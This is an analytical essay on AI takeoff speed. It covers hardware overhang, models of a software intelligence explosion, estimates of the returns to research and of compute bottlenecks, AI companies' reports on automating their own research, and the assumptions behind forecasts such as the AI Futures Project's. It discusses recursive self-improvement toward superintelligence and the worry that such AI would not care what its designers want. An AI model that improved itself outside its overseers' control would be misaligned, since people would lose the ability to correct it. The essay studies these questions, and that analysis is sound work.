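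With a base rate of 1% per decade, anyone should hesitate to expect a jump in a particular metric without a specific reason. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, and some of the causes resemble the mechanisms in the takeoff debate. Over a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending heavily on them, much as Shulman and Sandberg imagine for AI. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on this is weak. By that measure, nuclear weapons fit Greenblatt's picture of something powerful that is very expensive at first.

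The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this could not affect the Atlantic record until one had enough range to cross the ocean. Grace points out that people who followed the range and speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. In Byrnes's scenario, progress likewise makes no visible difference for years, until the new method outperforms language models.

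Even a clear jump in technology can be limited to a narrow range of uses. The first transatlantic telegraph delivered brief messages much faster than ships could, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The telegraph also failed after about a month.

### Overhang as a reason to hurry

Some people worried about AI have used the overhang argument to conclude that developers should advance as quickly as possible. They reason that if the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's computers, no single breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of fast copies, and society has time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this argument in 2023. They reject it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online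 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from ape to human minds was gradual, but still far too quick for other animals to adapt to. An AI that occupies much of the world's hardware might likewise be capable enough to find algorithms that let a thousand faster AIs run on the same hardware. They also note that a large amount of hardware becomes free when a training run ends. Most importantly, they doubt that anyone would learn from a rapid series of stronger systems how to make AI care about what its designers want.

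Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to pursue a dramatic expansion of computing hardware, and they take this as a sign that the argument was an excuse. His motives don't affect whether the argument is valid, but the expansion does, because hurrying reduces the overhang only if hardware grows at about the same pace whatever AI developers do. If success in AI pays for more data centres, hurrying increases the hardware available to the next algorithm. Keeping every processor busy doesn't remove the overhang either, since an owner can replace language models with something better.

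Shulman and Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but Sandberg asked who would want to do that. They also suggested speeding up brain emulation so that it would arrive while hardware was still the bottleneck. Sandberg acknowledged that if neuroscience became the bottleneck instead, emulations would also have a hardware overhang.

### Signs to look for

The price of the first system with a new ability would be strong evidence about whether Greenblatt or Byrnes is right. If Greenblatt is right, a new learning method will first match experts when run on a very large cluster, perhaps at a higher cost than hiring them, and become cheaper over the following years. If Byrnes is right, a small group with a few processors will be the first to match experts, and the method will improve enormously within months.

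The progress of language models matters too, because Byrnes believes that no amount of further training will enable them to do certain things, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. If systems descended from language models manage this, he is wrong about their limits, although a far more efficient algorithm might still exist. If they stall for years while spending keeps rising, his view becomes more likely. Developers would also support Greenblatt's view if they kept incorporating new methods into existing systems, as they did with reinforcement learning.

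Byrnes expects the decisive method to look like an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, so a lack of public warning is not evidence against his view. People who want earlier evidence could track how much data and compute small experimental systems need to learn something new, and compare those amounts with what the best transformers need for the same task. One commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, have matched it without substantially surpassing it. If a small system needed a thousandth as much data and compute as the best transformers on many unrelated tasks, that would be a reason to expect a large overhang, even if the system could not yet do anything useful.

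## Whether AI could find better algorithms on fixed hardware

A common reply to doubts about missing algorithms is that AI will find them itself. Once AI systems can do AI research, a data centre full of them could make discoveries faster than any human laboratory, and each discovery would make the systems better at research. This works only if people first find the algorithms that make AI good at research, and later discoveries then come quickly enough for a fast takeoff on whatever hardware exists.

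A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. Fixing the hardware is a simplification, because real companies would keep buying chips. The assumption isolates what algorithms can contribute, and it suits a takeoff that lasts months, because a chip factory takes years to build.

### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the feedback with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computer can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer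 than the last, so progress fizzles out.

Now suppose that the number of papers grows only by half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns to software research, written *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). By then there are twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

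2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter. The table assumes that the first one takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.3 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
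| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 2.7 months |

Mathematically, *r* = 1 separates a fizzle from an explosion, but the early months look similar on both sides of it. Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency would grow about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to how much the capacity of leading AI systems now grows in a year, including growth from hardware and spending. This growth would also start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

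Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of *r*. In image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for SAT solvers. A much cruder comparison for algorithms in general gives an *r* of about 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

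Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures for AI. Improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, multiply the gains from better training and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, since the estimates count only reductions in the compute needed for old ones. Their best guess is between 1 and 4 for a period in which researchers had more compute every year. For fixed hardware, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2.

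That final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The adjustments are judgments, and the two upward ones are as large as the difference between those outcomes. The historical rates are also flawed because part of the software progress they measure came from better data and from algorithms whose advantage grew with compute.

Whatever *r* is today, it must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed amount of hardware can do only so much. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should lie just above the human level. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably train with far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to make training more efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends the analysis by modelling the distance to the limits and the initial speed-up from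 automation.

### When experiments run short

The toy model leaves out experiments. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and one small computer for testing would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs in this way:

*F* = (½ *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½ *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

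*F* is research output per month, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (human or artificial) and *σ* is the elasticity. The two halves give both inputs equal weight. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*). If *K* and *L* both start at 1 and only labour grows, output grows by these factors:

| Growth in labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.8 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
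| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

When compute is fixed, the gain from adding labour is limited to a factor of 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)) if the elasticity of substitution between the two (*σ*) is below 1, and is unlimited otherwise.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts a formula of this kind into a model of algorithmic progress, in which algorithm quality *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*. *φ* determines whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. In this notation, *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*). If labour and compute substitute easily (*σ* above 1), an explosion requires *r* > 1, as in the toy model. At exactly *σ* = 1 with equal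 weights, it requires *r* > 2, which is the top of Forethought's range.

If *σ* is below 1, AI labour can raise research output only up to the ceiling, and an explosion requires *φ* > 1. With *φ* > 1, progress would accelerate without limit even if the number of human researchers never grew. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. But a ceiling doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. At an elasticity of 0.8, research could run up to 16 times as fast, which would initially fit five years of progress into about four months.

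To estimate *σ*, they looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers' pay rose while the price of compute fell sharply. In the model, if pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-conscious company increases its compute per employee by *σ*%. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and fitted two versions of the model.

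The first version measures experiment compute in FLOP and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its leading model, and gives −0.10. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though computation became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

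The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into research each year, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, the second version would be affected most, because assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of large experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

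The first version's result also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. In one of the paper's checks, a different calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from above the critical value of 1 to below it. The margin of error around 0.89 does include 1.

### Small experiments and large ones

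The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, so a laboratory with fixed hardware can run more of them. Forethought relies on this effect. But if every useful experiment has to resemble the best current model, the number of experiments that fit on the hardware stays the same, because better algorithms make the experiments and the best model more powerful by the same factor.

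Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to extend this practice, remove errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and favour work that needs little compute, such as prompting. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the full size doesn't change the condition for an explosion if human researchers can already do the same. To change the condition, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

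In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago examined which past inventions needed large experiments. He separates those that already help small models from those that help little, or even do harm, until a developer has a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, is in the second group. The first tests, in 2019, mainly used models too small to run short of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became important in much larger models.

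His team also trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at any size (layer normalization, a newer encoding of word positions, and a faster way to compute attention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances that need scale, nearly all of it to the transformer and its derivatives. He concludes that AI could make some progress on fixed hardware, but that the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI can find the rare large advances.

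DeepSeek-V3 shows how computing power and algorithms interact. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, and the model's final training run took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful processors for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek made up for the difference with better algorithms, but the most valuable of them work best in large models, so a laboratory with only a few processors could not have copied its success.

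Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few laboratories can run full-sized ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of advanced processors. This reply partly supports Davidson, because a company with today's hardware can run many medium-sized experiments, and those may be enough to identify the large advances.

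Josephson's experiments used only one size of model, so they could not measure how the value of an advance changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested several sizes, and in their small experiments the transformer already needed only about an eighth as much compute as the older LSTM. Small experiments can therefore show that an invention is promising even when they greatly understate its eventual value. This helps researchers with fixed hardware, but they may have to build the large model to find out which of many promising inventions matters.

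Large models also take months to train, however quickly the AI researchers think. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a better system. Runs could then keep getting shorter, so training time might delay an explosion but not prevent it. This works only if efficiency keeps improving by large factors, since any gain used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the systems.

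### Why more copies may not be enough

Models of this kind usually measure all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, running more copies of a weak AI may never produce what a better AI could.

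Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research AI produces on them per unit of inference compute. Efficiency here includes getting better at a task that AI can already do, which is not how people normally use the word. He still assumes that many weak attempts at a single task can replace one good one, but he considers this assumption more tolerable for one task than for research as a whole.

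Let *L* be the amount of human labour, *X* the amount of AI labour that the fixed hardware supplies, *α* the share of tasks AI can do, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Total research can't exceed either of two limits:

*L* + *X*  and  *L* × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)).

If the hardware supplies as much labour as a company's human researchers do, research can at most double, even if AI can do every task. Making the AI more efficient raises this limit, but improving its capability without its efficiency spreads the same labour over more tasks.

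The second limit applies even if AI labour is unlimited, and it rises as AI becomes more capable. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, research can grow at most about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks, 370-fold when it can do 90%, and 134,000-fold when it can do 99%. Even if people concentrate on the remaining tasks, those tasks still limit research. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both limits to rise quickly enough, and its pace depends on whichever rises more slowly.

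Each limit has its own returns, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both returns have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of yearly progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

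There is no list of all the tasks in AI research, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software. He then estimated how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still had to do, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

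To represent the uncertainty, he drew each input at random from a range 200,000 times.

| Returns | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for two of its inputs extend further down than up. One input, the division of work between short and long tasks, is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting the elasticity to zero would lower them by nearly as much, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5.

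Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, but this isn't the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different percentage. The data describe past AI development and come from different periods, and the calculation assumes that his model is correct. The model leaves out experiment compute, so if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, progress could stall even when both returns exceed 1. The percentage could also be too low, because the model never allows full automation and treats AI with better judgment than any human about what to study as only more efficient.

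He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it has the lower returns in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's central rate depends on how he weighted the four estimates. He gave half the weight to the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance, which is the closest match to the quantity used in the model, although the data cover few AI models and a short period. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, and it is less than a tenth of the highest. Giving all four equal weight would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92. Counting experiment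 compute as a research input, which he allows for at the edge of his range, would lower them to 0.80. Using the price data alone would raise them to 1.36.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask how much each improvement in AI now helps with research. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The feedback has three steps:

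1. More research makes algorithms more efficient. From past data, they assume that efficiency doubles once when research effort doubles, so *r* = 1.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. More capable models make research more productive. Hardly anyone has measured this step.

Progress can sustain itself only if the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency double research productivity, so that the next doubling comes just as quickly. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

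Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, though the survey figure is probably too high. At 9%, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

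The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The conclusion also depends on the first step, where Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess for all training, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than it did when Ho and colleagues collected their data, which would lower *r* again. Both papers thus depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

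Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may not last, because AI could greatly improve one part of training and leave another unchanged. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute used by one to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where a computer can easily check the result, as when AI rewrites a program to run faster. A new architecture takes much longer to test.

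An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become excellent at lowering a measurable training error but improve much more slowly at tasks with no clear score, such as running a company. It could then speed up AI research without becoming generally superintelligent. But narrow progress might lead to a broader advance, for example if an AI optimizing benchmarks found a learning algorithm that needs far less data.

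### What the AI companies report

Most of the recent evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 categories of work, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over each. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. As Tadepalli notes, the company has published only total shares, without the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the figures.

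Even if AI completely automated the 26%, the effect on research might be modest. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on 26% of the tasks would raise total research by at most a factor of about 2.2. The speed of the change is stronger evidence than the 26% itself, because a share that can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months might soon be high enough for this limit to matter much less, unless the remaining tasks are much harder to automate.

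Other figures measure activity more than progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI finds AI coding useful, but the figure doesn't show how much it helped research or how small the share was at first.

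Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while the models released in 2025 had won half the time. This comparison is more relevant to the search for algorithms, because choosing what to try is the research skill that people most often expect AI to lack. However, Anthropic again designed the test and reported the result.

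In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set its priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The system therefore appears to help substantially with research that people have planned, which is much less than the automated researcher in Forethought's model does.

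AI users' own reports also have weaknesses. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. In an earlier METR trial, which randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task, AI slowed them down. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but nobody has published a comparable trial inside a leading AI laboratory that measures the effect on discoveries.

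Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they spend on experiments and on AI researchers, and how much training compute their new models use. They would also like companies to assign labour and compute to research teams at random. This would directly measure the elasticity of substitution between the two, but it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

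Asking managers about the effect of doubling labour would probably not establish the elasticity, because few could judge such a small difference. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2. With ten times the labour, the factors are 1.8 and 4.3. A company could test the larger increase by giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers while holding their experiment compute fixed.

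## Stating and defending an assumption about learning algorithms

An experiment of that kind would show how well AI labour can replace compute. Even an exact answer wouldn't complete an argument for a fast takeoff, because anyone who makes such an argument also assumes several other things about the learning algorithm. Writers who start from hardware often state none of them. There are six:

1. Existence: some algorithm that people could run produces the ability in question.
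2. Discovery: someone will find it, by some kind of search and by some date.
3. Compute: developers can afford the compute to train it and to run it.
4. Data: developers can get the data or experience it needs.
5. Transfer: what it learns on some tasks carries over to the others that matter.
6. Improvement: after the first success, people or AI systems can quickly make it better.

### What can support each assumption

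The brain shows that an algorithm for human-level ability exists, provided that a computer can do what a brain does. There is no living example of ability far beyond that, only theoretical results such as AIXI, which needs unlimited compute. The most common mistake is to infer that people will find an algorithm soon because one exists. Researchers failed for decades to copy the brain even though they could study it.

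The evidence for when an advance will come depends on what is still missing. If developers only need more of what they already do, the trend in their results is good evidence for a few years. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the goal requires an invention, no trend shows when it will come, and forecasters rely on base rates and expert judgement. The group cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Those descriptions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap makes the answers weak evidence about either date. A typical error is to date a discovery by a trend in something else, such as the price of processors.

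Compute is the easiest of the six to quantify. Controlled experiments show how a known method's performance changes with compute, at least near the sizes tested. For systems that nobody has built, forecasters base their estimates on the brain. Davidson (2023) calculates in *Takeoff speeds report* that a brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour to rent, since an A100 processor did 10^14 FLOP per second for $1 an hour and a brain may need ten times that. This is the price of running a human-level system that already exists, and people are wrong to treat it as the price of developing one.

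Controlled experiments can also measure how much data a method needs, as Kim and colleagues did with a fixed stock of text. People often count stored data but forget how long it takes to gather new experience, for example from a drug trial. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names data efficiency and continual learning as the two most plausible limitations of current systems. But he thinks AI might automate AI research without human-level ability in either, because developers could train on what many deployed copies learn.

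Transfer is harder to support, because every test covers only the tasks that somebody chose. The best evidence comes from tasks that differ from those in training and are as long and as vaguely defined as real work. Many writers instead infer from high scores in programming and mathematics that a system can also run a company, where nobody can check each answer.

The main evidence about how fast learning algorithms will improve is past rates of return on research, which usually fall. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Theoretical limits mean that improvement must eventually end, but we can't tell from them how fast it will be before then. The typical error is to take a rate measured while compute,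 data and staff were all growing and apply it to a period in which only one of them grows.

### A million geniuses in a data centre

Someone who argues that "this data centre has a million times the brain's computing power, so it could hold a million geniuses" needs six assumptions in addition to the arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct if a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second and the data centre does 10^21.

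| Hidden assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm exists that does a genius's work with a brain's computing power | Supported | Human geniuses have one, though it may not suit digital chips |
| Someone has found it, or will while the data centre is in use | Disputed | Forecasts run from 2027 to well past 2040 |
| One copy runs on 10^15 FLOP per second, and someone can afford the training | Disputed | Estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000, and training costs extra |
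| Each copy can become a genius in its field with the experience available | Unsupported | Where feedback is slow, it would have to learn from as little as people do, and no known algorithm does |
| Skill on tested tasks extends to everything else a genius does | Disputed | Results are strong where a computer can check them and much thinner elsewhere |
| A million copies would soon produce much better AI | Disputed | Estimates of the returns to research lie on both sides of the threshold |

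The number of copies is also uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so the same data centre could run anywhere from ten thousand to a hundred million copies. A million copies of one trained model would also differ from a million geniuses because the copies would all start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots.

Even real geniuses would need laboratories and factories. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. New technology would raise that limit, but someone has to develop it and build the equipment.

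A defensible version of the sentence would be "If someone trains a system that does a top researcher's work on 10^15 FLOP per second, this data centre has enough arithmetic for a million copies." That is useful for planning for such a system, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Published forecasts are more careful than the slogan, and most include assumptions about algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 model is now of historical interest because its inputs are out of date, but it shows how a forecaster can quantify such assumptions. It used the method of Cotra's biological anchors and added the effect of AI on AI research.

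Davidson measures takeoff mainly as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could automate the tasks profitably within a year. He separates this from the effect on the economy, which regulation or a shortage of equipment could delay for decades.

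A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, states the central premise. AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute and with work on better algorithms. The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute the last task needs than the first fifth of the tasks, and on how fast effective compute grows:

years of takeoff = log(gap) / log(growth per year).

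Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. Takeoff then lasts four years if the gap is 10,000-fold and two years if it is 100-fold. Both times get shorter once AI helps with research, because growth speeds up. Any estimate of the gap depends on an assumption about how well learning transfers between jobs. The gap is small if a system that can do some jobs can do nearly all of them with a little more training, and large if the hardest jobs need a much bigger system.

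Davidson supports his estimate of the cost of running a human-level system with rental prices and an estimate for the brain. He has no comparable support for the gap, because nobody has yet observed AI crossing it. He says that his measures of AI's collective abilities are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today".

Davidson's settings gave human-level AI in about 2040. As with Cotra's forecast, newer growth rates give a much earlier date, in the late 2020s or early 2030s according to the AI Futures Project. Updating the growth rates doesn't test the premise of continuity, which would be false if Byrnes is right that one undiscovered algorithm makes the present trend irrelevant.

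### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project based its three-stage model on trends in what AI systems can do instead of on the brain. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point the company would also rather lose its human researchers than stop using AI. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or can improve no further.

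| Assumption | Davidson (2023) | AI Futures Project (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Enough effective compute yields AI that can do every cognitive task | AI will eventually do every coding task better than people |
| Discovery | Steady progress, with no single missing invention | Present trends lead to the Automated Coder |
| Compute | Training requirement based on the brain | Training requirement inferred from the trends |
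| Data | Part of the brain-based requirement | Data improve in proportion to algorithms |
| Transfer | One scale of effective compute for all tasks | Rough conversion from research skill to general ability |
| Improvement | Research with diminishing returns | Research judgement improves while ideas get harder to find |

The original version, from late 2025, estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Nobody knew what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other trends, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift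 of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three trends gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he had guessed the missing inputs for each. He didn't calculate the results beforehand, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

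After the Automated Coder, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case of the 2025 version, each doubling of software efficiency improves the AI's taste enough to make research about 19% more productive, but it also makes the next doubling about 24% harder. Better taste alone therefore doesn't keep up. Each doubling of research speed takes

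2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the last, where 0.315 describes how fast ideas get harder to find and 0.248 how fast taste improves. The formula is the one from Forethought's toy model, with *r* at 0.79. But the inputs are uncertain, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter. The model also lets compute grow, so a takeoff can be quick without this feedback.

Estimates of how fast taste improves rest largely on judgement. The forecasters based theirs on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures, and adjusted them in August 2026 after seeing an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Lifland raised his figure from 2.1 to 2.3, Halstead chose 2.69 and Kokotajlo kept 3. If the 0.248 scales in proportion to these figures, starting from Lifland's earlier 2.1, and nothing else changes, it becomes 0.27 for Lifland, 0.32 for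 Halstead and 0.35 for Kokotajlo. An explosion from taste alone needs more than 0.315, which puts Lifland below the threshold, Halstead almost exactly on it and Kokotajlo above it.

The assumption about data has even less support, and Lifland lengthened his forecast partly because data might run short. The AI Futures Project also calls its step from research skill to general ability very rough. It says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

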